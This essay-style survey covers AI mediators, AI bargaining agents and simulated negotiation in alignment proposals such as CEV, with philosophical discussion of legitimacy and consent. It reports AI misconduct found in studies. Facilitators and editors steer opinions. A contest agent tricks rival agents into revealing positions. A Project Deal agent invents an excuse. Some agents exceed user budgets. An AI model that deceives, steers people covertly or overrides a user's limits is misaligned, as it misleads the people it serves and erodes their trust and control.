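### When a mediator steers

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put AI into live conversations. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and their answers determined where $7,200 in donations went. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the total. In the second study, some discussions had no facilitator, some had an AI that summarised what people said, and some had an AI that asked questions when it detected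 a problem such as agreement without reasons.

AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but these groups already agreed so much that there was little room for improvement. Nor is this a direct test of the Habermas Machine, which works with written opinions and takes longer. Facilitation did change what the groups decided. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the AI that asked questions and 3.8 points smaller with the AI that summarised. The transcripts suggest this was partly because the AI repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more official. These figures are exploratory because Parisi and colleagues had not designed the studies to test for steering.

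Participants still preferred having an AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But they did not take measurably more equal turns than groups without an AI, and they sent slightly fewer messages. A group's satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether its mediator is neutral.

An AI can also steer opinion when it only edits what people write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve posts on disputed subjects while preserving their meaning, but the models still shifted the opinions expressed. One model from Google's Gemma family made posts more favourable on every topic tested except atheism.

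Small edits can add up when people respond to one another. In the mathematical model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, people combine their starting opinion with what they see of their neighbours' opinions. The AI edits an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion the AI pulls towards, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, gives 20% of the weight to that starting opinion and 80% to what they see, and the AI has m = 0.9 and ν = 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. But people then move towards the edited opinions, and the AI edits their new opinions too. Opinions stop moving when

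x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1)

which gives x ≈ 0.64. The final shift is nearly three times the size of the first edit. The AI behaves like an extra neighbour who talks to everybody and never changes its mind.

In this model, every message passes through the same AI many times. The Habermas Machine has only two rounds, and Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between which way its statements leaned and which way groups moved. A long negotiation between A and B through one mediator would be closer to the model. Whoever sets the mediator's instructions could then affect the settlement, perhaps without meaning to. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature that explains posts on the social network X. It gave supporting context more often to posts against abortion than to posts for abortion rights, and they traced this difference to a single guideline in its instructions.

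### Minority views in a summary

A summary leaves things out, and an unusual opinion is easy to drop. But minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the Habermas Machine's first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group (29%). The weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism. However, outside raters saw no significant difference between the AI and the human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. After the discussions, the majority had grown in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

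These averages could hide people whom the AI understands badly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves, which would in effect misrecord their votes. *Agora* (2026) reports concerns that using language models to summarise opinions on Pol.is could misrepresent people and give too much power to whoever interprets them. On the original Pol.is, people in a minority could at least see their own statements as they had written them.

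Hiding a dissenter's identity can protect them, but it may also weaken their message. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. When an AI raised its own counterarguments, the junior members felt less isolated and more satisfied. When it paraphrased their private views and mixed them with its own points, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The senior members discounted messages they thought a machine had written, so the junior members saw the group ignore their views even after the AI relayed them.

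Replacing the participants with language models may lose even more dissent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups ended up agreeing more than the human groups they were meant to reproduce.

### Agents that bargain for people

An AI can also negotiate for one side. Companies already use such agents where human negotiators would cost too much. In 2022, for example, Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate contracts with suppliers it could not deal with individually.

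In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations, some over a single price and others over several issues, such as the terms of a lease or a job. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals, so they earned more overall in the negotiations over several issues, even though they got less from each deal. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. The best all-round agent worked out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted before it negotiated, and it reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

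All the agents in the contest used the same model, so only their instructions could make a difference. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when the models differ. In December 2025, the company's AI, Claude, briefly interviewed each of 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them without further supervision. In the version of the market that counted, where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Surveyed participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

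In two other versions, each person was equally likely to get a stronger or a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the typical item cost $12. It sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with the weaker model did not notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as just as fair. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

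Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products such as cars and electronic devices, and found larger gaps between more unequal models. As sellers, most of the models made about 9.6 times the total profit of the weakest, GPT-3.5. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was the weakest, while changing the buyer's model altered it by at most 2.6 points when the seller was the weakest.

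Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets, paid more than the retail price, or argued until they ran out of turns. Buyer agents with large budgets settled too early and got smaller discounts, although they were told to get the lowest price they could. An agent can therefore reveal its user's limit through its behavior, without stating the number.

AI agents still sometimes fail to reach deals, as people do. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) tested AI buyers in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and markets where sellers may misdescribe their goods. On average, the buyers reached agreement about 70% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. One buyer offered $480, went down to $475 and $450, then returned to $480 and accepted. Higher opening prices also led the models to pay more, as they do with people. The best buyer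 paid about $445 on average when the seller opened at $550 and about $432 when the seller opened at $520.

Most of these experiments used models weaker than today's, so blunders like the $480 offer may become rare. But *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found persistent biases and exploitative patterns in the frontier models of late 2025. Better models for everyone also will not remove the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, because it depends on the gap between the two sides' agents. If A could afford a much better agent than B, A might get three-quarters of what it wants on bodies as well as on the land, and B might call the result fair.

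Agents help when a negotiation has many parties or issues, because they can hold far more conversations than human delegates could, and one agent can keep every issue in view at once. But they may lack relevant information about their users. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned because nobody had told his agent about the first. Similarly, if a member of A mistakenly reports caring equally about land and bodies, an agent will bargain skilfully on the basis of that mistake.

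### Easier lying

Agents do little to solve the problem of hidden information, and they could make it worse. An AI that collects private reports and proposes a price is the coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, so however intelligent it is, it can't complete every worthwhile trade if people can misreport what they want. An agent can also work out the most profitable misreport much more easily than its user could. When A and B both misreported their priorities in the earlier example, they risked losing all the gains from the exchange, and two skilled agents told to win might lose those gains every time.

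In Vaccaro and colleagues' contest, the agent that took the most value from its deals did so by tricking other agents into revealing their positions, then using that information to push for better terms. The other agents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for how satisfying it was to deal with, which kept it from winning the overall prize. Negotiators who will meet again or have a reputation to protect have some reason to avoid this tactic, but that reason may be weaker in a settlement over who controls a powerful AI, which may happen only once.

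Agents can also say false things without being asked to. In Project Deal, one agent explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. That was harmless, but a false claim about a group's sacred land would do harm. So far, the evidence that agents leak secrets and make things up is much better than the evidence on how often they lie for advantage. Project Deal gave them little reason to lie for advantage, since its market was a friendly one among colleagues.

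### Bargaining over small things

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people could settle many conflicts without a regulator deciding the outcome. Suppose a builder would gain $2,000 by working at night, and the noise would cost each of 1,000 neighbours $3 in lost sleep. If the law allows the work, the neighbours could each pay the builder $2.50 not to do it. The builder would receive $2,500, and everyone would be better off. But if arranging this takes each neighbour $5 worth of time, nobody will bother. If an AI agent can arrange it for ten cents per neighbour, the deal becomes worthwhile.

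Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI agents could make bargains like this practical on a large scale. Society could then settle by agreement many disputes that it now settles with general rules or not at all. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce the market costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but could also flood markets with messages and obscure prices. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

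If AI makes bargaining easier, people who disagree about morality could make many more trades like Victoria and Paul's. Their agents could find each other among millions of people, check that the trade suited both sides and monitor whether each kept to it. The Lakota and the climbers could bargain over single days and routes instead of one rule for the whole year. Project Deal offers some evidence that agents can find such matches, since its agents paired buyers with sellers among more than 500 items. It did not compare the agents with colleagues trading without them, so it cannot show how much effort the agents saved.

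Even when AI agents make bargaining easy, people are still tempted to pretend they don't care so that others will pay. A neighbour whose agent claims they don't mind the noise gets a quiet night without paying if the others pay enough to stop it. If 200 of the 1,000 neighbours do this, the other 800 together offer exactly $2,000, and the builder has no reason to accept. Agents could ask the remaining neighbours for more, but that would give more people a reason to pretend.

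Who ends up better off also depends on who starts with which rights. If the law gives the neighbours a right to quiet, the builder would have to pay them at least $3,000 for something worth $2,000, so he won't buy it. Coase's argument implies that the night is quiet whichever side holds the right, but the neighbours are $2,500 better off if they hold it, because they don't have to pay the builder. If they don't hold it, a poor neighbour might be unable to pay $2.50 for sleep that matters a great deal. Agents can bargain quickly from whatever rights and wealth people have, but they cannot decide whether those are fair. Members of A who hold the land sacred would object to a daily auction for it however little the auction cost.

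Agents save the most time when nobody has to check their work. Someone who had to approve hundreds of small bargains a day would gain little from having an agent. In Project Deal, the employees approved nothing until the trading was over. Their agents used an interview of less than ten minutes to predict what each person would accept, and acted on that prediction. As bargaining takes less time and effort, more agreements will rest on an AI's predictions instead of people's actual consent.

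## Designs in which predicted people bargain

The employees in Project Deal had at least chosen to take part and said what they wanted. An AI could instead extrapolate each person's values, simulate a negotiation between the predicted people, and act on the settlement they reach.

Negotiation and extrapolation would each make up for a weakness of the other. Extrapolation may leave people in disagreement, and eight billion people can't all negotiate. A simulated negotiation could settle what extrapolation leaves open, and it can include everyone the AI can model, even infants and future people. The simulated people also can't bluff, because the AI already models their values. But someone has to write the rules of the negotiation, and the best-known rules turned out to have a serious flaw.

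### A parliament inside one mind

The rules come from a proposal for how a single person could act when unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) describes a "parliamentary model" he was developing with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result.

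If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes always wins, the delegates for a theory with 51% of the votes would never have to bargain. Bostrom therefore supposes that all delegates expect a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This belief gives small groups of delegates something to bargain with. In fact, the person always does whatever gets the most votes, so they never have to act on an option that hardly any delegate supports.

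Bostrom imagines someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. This person might donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the egoist delegates in the parliament think the donation is 5% of what is at stake and the rest of the person's life is 95%. Without a deal, they have a 90% chance of winning each matter, so they expect 90% of what they want. If they concede the donation in return for the utilitarians' votes on everything else, they get 95% for certain. If the utilitarians think the donation is 80% of what is at stake, the same deal takes them from an expected 10% to a certain 80%. With these shares of delegates, the egoists benefit from any such deal in which they give up less than 10% of what they want.

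In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord worked out the model in more detail. Their delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before they vote. In one example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty think eating pork is always wrong. If Kira followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie. But sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie and ten firmly oppose the clams, while nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, although few delegates would put it first.

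They also expected the model to resist fanaticism, because a theory gets delegates according to its probability, however high the stakes are under that theory. They were more worried about consistency. If the parliament decides one matter at a time, its choices can form a cycle, like those of Condorcet's three voters. Deciding everything in a single vote prevents this, but no person could work out the result.

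Real voters would soon notice that the lottery never took place, so they need a real one. Heitzig and Simmons's *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* presents a method that relies on chance only when people fail to agree. Suppose 60 members of group A and 40 of group B vote on A's way, B's way and the exchange. Each voter can promise to support the exchange as long as fewer than some chosen percentage of voters refuse. If everyone makes such a promise, the exchange is certain to win. If too many refuse, the promises lapse and a randomly drawn ballot decides. A then has only a 60% chance of getting its way, so it can't rely on its majority. In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, the method produced total welfare comparable to that of common voting methods.

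### Delegates for people

The Arbital page on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the parliamentary model to humanity. Each delegate represents an extrapolated person instead of a moral theory, and the parliament decides what the AI does. The page uses the model to reassure people with unusual values. A campaigner for animals, for example, should not need to seize control of the AI to protect them. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligent AI could supply whatever they needed, so a small group that cared intensely could use its influence on that one issue to win protections for animals.

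The model also helps group B, because a majority vote would give A everything. If the delegates fail to agree, they expect one of them, chosen at random, to decide everything. Under this random-dictator baseline, with 60 delegates for A and 40 for B, A expects 6 points and B expects 4. The exchange gives each group 8, and Nash's rule selects it.

But people, unlike the moral theories voting in Kira's head, can suffer when they lose, and some people want others to suffer.

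### What a fanatic can demand

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) assumes that extrapolation works perfectly and that every delegate faithfully represents one person. In its scenario, the delegates vote once, on which AI to build. A tiny number of the people represented are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt the heretics as much as possible.

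The fanatics' and heretics' delegates all believe in the lottery, so they think that votes for the maximum punishment give it a small chance of happening. The fanatics' delegates will vote for it unless someone offers them a better deal. The heretics' delegates can remove that chance only by agreeing to a lesser punishment and voting for it themselves. If they dread the maximum enough, they will agree. The lesser punishment then gets nearly all the votes, and the AI carries it out.

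To put numbers on this, suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one fanatic. Each ordinary person values a good future at +1 and the fanatic's rule at −100. Under the random-dictator baseline, each of them expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore accept a future worth nothing to them, because zero is better than −0.01. If the fanatic's rule is worth −1,000, they expect 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so they would accept serious harm, up to nine times as bad as the good future is good. These are the worst terms they would accept, and they might bargain for better ones.

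The fanatic also has to prefer the deal to the lottery. If the fanatic's satisfaction grew in proportion to the others' suffering, neither side could gain by replacing the lottery with a certain outcome. Cederborg assumes that the fanatic would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, which leaves room for a bargain. The bargain ruins the ordinary people. Without it, the good future would win by 99 votes to one, since no lottery is actually held. Their delegates give up a certain victory because they don't know how the AI will count the votes.

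The smaller the share of fanatics, the worse the threat must be. If one person in 100 is a fanatic, ordinary people expect to lose only if the fanatic's rule is more than 99 times as bad as the good future is good, and if the share is one in eight billion, it must be about eight billion times as bad. Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could devise something that terrible. The argument also depends on delegates who take tiny probabilities at face value, as a strict calculation of expected utility requires, whereas many people would ignore a one-in-eight-billion chance of anything. The flaw also appears in less extreme cases. A reviewer of the post suggests a group of five people, one of them a sadist, dividing cake and spankings, where the sadist's rule only has to be more than four times as bad as the cake is good.

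*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise the model, reproduces a comment in which Bostrom says he had wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates. A ban on blackmail would not stop the fanatics, because they would do the harm even if nobody could offer them anything. Like the campaigner for animals, they use their influence on the matter they care about most.

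Yudkowsky conceded the flaw that Cederborg objects to in his 2023 note on the Arbital page. He called people with such wishes "spoilants" and pointed out that the same resources may produce far more harm than good. He concluded that a negotiation should not start from the random-dictator baseline.

### Changing the rules

A designer could drop the lottery and let the most popular option win. Cederborg notes that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. The designer could instead keep the bargaining and choose another disagreement point, but some of the obvious choices fail too.

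One candidate for the disagreement point is each party's worst outcome. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use a version of Nash's rule that gives more weight to parties with more delegates. They prove that if two parties want opposite things, and the only choices are two options and lotteries between them, this disagreement point gives the same result as a random dictator. With this disagreement point, the ordinary people would be back at −0.01.

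Another candidate is a world without the AI, which would give everyone a veto. But a fanatic might think an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI. That fanatic would veto every future the others could want, so no Pareto improvement would exist.

Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any wish about a person, whom Cederborg calls Steve, unless the wish shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates. The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve meets neither condition, so their delegates can no longer vote for it, and Steve's delegate no longer has to make concessions to stop it.

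The repair works against the fanatics, but it also affects people who are not cruel. Suppose A wants to stop B's members from altering their bodies because it thinks people should keep the bodies they were born with. This is a wish about B's members, and they would not approve of it, so the AI ignores it. B gets its 8 points for bodies without conceding anything, so it has no reason to trade away its claim to the land, which is still in dispute. If the groups settle the land by a lottery weighted by their numbers, A expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points and B expects 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.8. Under the original parliament, each would have had 8. The repair therefore favours people who want to be left alone over people who care how others live. Many readers will welcome that, but A could reasonably say that the designer has built in a moral position.

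The AI also has to decide which wishes are benevolent. If A wants to ban bodily alteration because it believes the procedures make people ill, its wish may count as concern for B's well-being. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the rule removes the threat from fanatics. That seems right for a fanatic who simply wants heretics to suffer, but it is less clear for one who sincerely believes that pain saves their souls. It is also not obvious which wishes are "about" Steve, since cutting down the forest around his house affects him as much as many rules about his conduct.

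The rule as Cederborg states it protects only the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so it does not cover new beings that a sadist might want to create and torment. The sadist could still extract concessions from people who cared about such beings, because those people would still dread the lottery. A designer could extend the protection to animals and created minds, but would then have to say who approves on their behalf.

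Cederborg regards the repair as necessary but not sufficient. Cederborg argues that any AI that does what a group wants gives Steve almost no influence over which wishes about him it adopts, because billions of other people outweigh him. Cederborg therefore opposes every version of CEV, which goes further than the example supports. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal required wishes to cohere and made it easier to block agreement than to create it, so a wish that 99 people in 100 strongly oppose should fail. But Steve would have less protection if most people wanted to hurt him.

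### Bargains with people who are absent

Simulated negotiation does not have to wait for a superintelligent AI. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Sydney Levine and colleagues, proposes it for present-day systems whose decisions affect several people. Ideally, everyone affected would meet and negotiate. Since they usually can't, the AI can use "virtual bargaining", which means modelling what each person wants and working out what they would agree to. This takes a lot of computation, so in familiar cases the AI can follow a rule instead, such as not reading other people's files. Levine and colleagues treat such rules as stored results of earlier bargains. They suggest that the AI choose whichever method has the highest expected value of

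(person 1's gain × person 2's gain × … × person n's gain) − cost of the method

Nash's rule maximises the same product, but this comparison, unlike Nash's settlement, depends on the scale of each person's utilities. If the designer measures one person's gains in units a tenth of the size, the product becomes ten times larger while the figure it is compared with stays the same. So somebody has to choose the units before the AI can tell whether a bargain is worth simulating.

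Levine and colleagues tested four language models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In half of them, breaking the rule would do considerable harm for a small benefit to one person. In the other half, it would do little harm and benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules did well on the first kind of story and poorly on the second. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models allowed to choose between the methods usually applied the rule in the easy cases and bargained more often in the hard ones. This shortened their output, and it improved accuracy most for the smallest model.

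"Accuracy" here means matching the researchers' answers, which always favoured breaking the rule when everyone stood to benefit. The researchers did not ask anyone in the absent person's position whether they would consent. In one story, an AI can rescue a project by retrieving an old work email from a private archive belonging to Chloe, who is travelling and out of reach. Success would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and give Chloe two years of job security. When asked for a simple judgement, DeepSeek R1 answered no. After simulating a bargain, it concluded that Chloe would probably consent and answered yes, which the researchers count as correct. Chloe may well have agreed, but she might also have kept the archive private for reasons the AI knew nothing about.

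Predicted consent can also depend on terms that nobody has to honour. In another story, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace one flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The neighbour would surely agree in return for a share of the money, and the researchers count accepting the offer as correct. But the story lets Hank spend the money however he likes, so the neighbour may get none of it. A real neighbour could insist on a share before agreeing.

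### Training a model to reach agreement

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used simulated negotiation to train a language model, Qwen3-14B. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the best quality. Two copies of the model each took one persona and negotiated for up to seven rounds. A separate model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan and, if so, scored a summary of the plan from 0 to 5. Negotiations that ended without agreement scored zero. Training then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of dialogue that led to high scores.

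During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. Another AI judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent, depending on how the researchers sampled the answers. A model trained on the same scoring standard without negotiation was worse at resolving conflicts than the original. This suggests that the improvement did not come from the scoring standard alone, though Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test which part of their method produced it.

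The model was trained to promote "collective agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than to represent people. The scores measured this ideal and not how satisfied either persona would be, and the instructions told each copy to promote it and to take account of the other side's aims. Because failure to agree always scored zero, training discouraged the model from refusing a bad deal. A delegate for the members of A who hold the land sacred would sometimes have to refuse every offer, but one trained this way might agree to a compromise that those members would reject. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and they did not have people evaluate the results.

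One of their examples shows how a settlement can look better than it is. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and the AI judge prefers this to the original model's more complicated plan for an anonymous disclosure. A voluntary confession would satisfy both personas, but it depends on the client, who had no delegate in the negotiation. If the client refuses, the therapist faces the same choice as before, and the personas have not agreed on what to do.

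### What the prediction leaves out

Even a very good AI would misrepresent some people. If it modelled 99% of humanity correctly, it would still be wrong about 80 million people. Some errors would cancel out, but errors in the same direction would not, and a single model simulating every delegate is likely to repeat its mistakes. Bargaining rules can also magnify errors. In the example with 99 ordinary people, if the AI wrongly gave one of them a fanatic's wishes, the result would be the same terrible bargain that a real fanatic would cause.

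Real negotiators can reject a draft that misrepresents them, but a simulated delegate rejects it only if the AI predicts that the person would. The power to reject a draft therefore fails as a safeguard exactly when the AI is wrong about what someone would reject. This is a practical loss, however much moral force predicted consent may have.

In a real negotiation, the parties can estimate their disagreement point, which is what will happen if they fail to agree, such as a court ruling or a fight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when moral theories bargain in someone's imagination, there is no fact about what would happen without an agreement. The same is true of simulated people if the AI will act on their bargain whatever the real people do. The designer then has to choose a disagreement point, and that choice can affect the bargain as much as anyone's values do.

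Suppose A has 90 delegates and B has 10, and the groups value land and bodies as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weighted version of Nash's rule picks the settlement that maximises

(uA − dA)^0.9 × (uB − dB)^0.1

Three disagreement points that a designer might defend give these results:

| If the delegates fail to agree | Disagreement point | Settlement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its worst outcome | (0, 0) | (9, 4) |
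| One delegate, drawn by lot, decides everything | (9, 1) | (9.675, 1.3) |
| A court splits both matters evenly | (5, 5) | (8.375, 6.5) |

B's score is five times as high in the last row as in the middle one, even though everyone's values and number of delegates are the same in both. Participants in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* could not agree on which starting point to use. One thought the random dictator was the natural choice, because it describes what the delegates expect if they make no trades. Another suggested starting from the life of a typical, fairly decent person who gives to charity, tells white lies and cheats a little on taxes.

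The designer also decides which matters the delegates settle together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally divided between two moral theories. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. One theory gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing. If the theories' delegates settle each matter separately, Jenny flips a coin for each under Nash's rule, and the expected score is 0 for both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If they settle both together, she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 for each theory. Separate simulated negotiations could miss such trades, as separate committees can, and no real negotiator would be there to propose combining them.

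Letting people review the simulated bargain as a draft would restore part of what is missing. Levine and colleagues suggest producing training examples by having AI debaters represent different stakeholders and letting a human committee accept or reject the bargain the debaters reach. A committee might notice that a delegate misrepresents a whole group, but it could not check models of eight billion people, and most of the people affected would not be on it. With only two groups, A and B, the AI could show the draft to both. If A rejected it, the AI would learn that its prediction was wrong, and the groups could negotiate from there. They would still need a disagreement point that both recognised.

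## What each method can say to people who lose

A draft that both groups accept will leave some of their members worse off. Suppose they settle on the exchange, in which A decides about the land and B decides about bodily alteration. Mara belongs to A, but she would give 8 of her 10 points to bodily alteration and only 2 to land. The exchange gives her 2 points, while a court that split both matters evenly would have given her 5. Mara is a loser, meaning someone whose values the outcome overrides on a matter they care about. She may ask why she should accept the outcome.

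Her question is about legitimacy, meaning whether a decision gives even its losers reason to accept it. This differs from whether they do accept it, since a bad loser may reject a fair election, and people who hear only propaganda may be content with a government that cheated. The difference matters more with a powerful AI, because a system that could predict people in detail could probably also persuade most of them to accept whatever it had done. Gabriel distinguishes principles that someone can justify from principles that people have actively endorsed, and argues that endorsement makes principles binding in a way they otherwise would not be.

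If an AI had extrapolated Mara's wishes, its designers could tell her, "You would have agreed if you had known more." If A and B had negotiated, their delegates could tell her, "You, or someone acting for you, agreed to this."

### Agreement that nobody gave

To show why hypothetical contracts cannot bind actual people, Dworkin imagined an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be unfair to make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because they would have accepted that price on Monday.

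A defender of extrapolation can answer that Dworkin's owner would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas the extrapolated Mara agrees because she knows more. That difference is real, but predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting her consent. Even if a better-informed owner would gladly sell the painting, a buyer who took it without asking and left the money would be stealing it.

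Dworkin allowed that imaginary agreements can draw attention to good reasons. If poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing, one may say that they would all have agreed beforehand to deal again. That imaginary promise binds nobody, but it helps them see that dealing again is fair. By the same reasoning, Mara's predicted agreement should carry as much weight with her as the reasons behind it. If she opposes bodily alteration because she thinks it makes people ill, the AI can show her the medical trials, but if it predicts that she would change her mind after fifty years among altered people, it has little to show her today.

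Doctors act on predicted consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, because the patient cannot answer and waiting would be dangerous. They stop relying on the prediction once the patient wakes up. This justification does not apply to Mara, who can answer and objects.

In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know someone's "real" self can ignore what that person says, and even bully them in that self's name. Yudkowsky also distrusts humans who make this claim. He writes that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He would let an AI go further than a politician, but Mara would have to trust without proof that the AI predicts people better and has no tendency to meddle.

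She also could not examine the reasoning. Yudkowsky guesses that CEV would harm people if it argued with them or showed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for them. That worry about human independence is reasonable, but Mara could not then tell a correct prediction from a mistake or from a fraud by the AI's builders. Her protest would not be evidence of a mistake either, since the AI may have predicted that the present Mara would protest.

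Habermas distinguished justifications that someone works out alone from those addressed to the people affected, who can answer back. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes an AI that models people's objections in advance as a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, and notes that Habermas wanted actual discussion. An AI could combine the two by predicting Mara's objections, answering them as well as it can, and then asking her whether it has missed any.

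### Experts, crowds and one shared procedure

Proof that the exchange was morally right might justify imposing it on Mara. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that nobody has such proof, since reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there is a single right answer. Defenders of democratic methods want to offer a political justification instead, that everyone affected had a say. CEV fits this justification awkwardly because it counts everybody, as a democracy does, but lets an expert system decide what each person contributes.

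Perhaps the number of people who agree is evidence that Mara is wrong. Condorcet, who described the voting cycles, also proved in his "jury theorem" that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this assumes the question has a correct answer, which is in doubt. The theorem also gives little support to an AI's predictions, because one AI's predictions about eight billion people are not eight billion independent judgments.

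CEV's defenders have a better reply, which doesn't depend on Mara's predicted agreement. They can tell her that the AI used the same procedure for everybody, and that people chose it before anyone knew what it would produce. Losers often have reason to accept such a procedure. When a hospital has too little of a drug and draws lots, a patient who loses has no special complaint, even if the patient never agreed to the draw. Arbital adds that before anyone knows the results, nobody can easily persuade third parties that the AI should extrapolate one person's wishes instead of another's.

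The reply is weaker if people can guess the result. Rawls proposed that people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. But real people who choose a procedure for extrapolation know what they believe. Those who trust their elders over medical trials can foresee that they will probably lose if the AI acts on what people would want if they "knew more".

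A questioner told Yudkowsky they were uneasy that CEV might let a large majority overrule people who believe in inalienable rights. Yudkowsky asked whether the questioner would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over everyone else. The questioner answered that the minority should have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky objected, as he does to any built-in protection, that programmers would then be choosing for all humankind. But he admitted that he might be wrong, and that if libertarians are right, he should not design a procedure that allows coercion. Someone in the minority could reply that when nobody knows which view is correct, wrongly leaving people alone is usually easier to forgive than wrongly coercing them.

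### The Last Judge and the contributors' vote

A shared procedure gives losers a reason to accept the result only if it works as its designers described. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would review the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. Programmers could also halt the project, but they could not adjust its results. He would limit them to perhaps three versions, because even choosing among three gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

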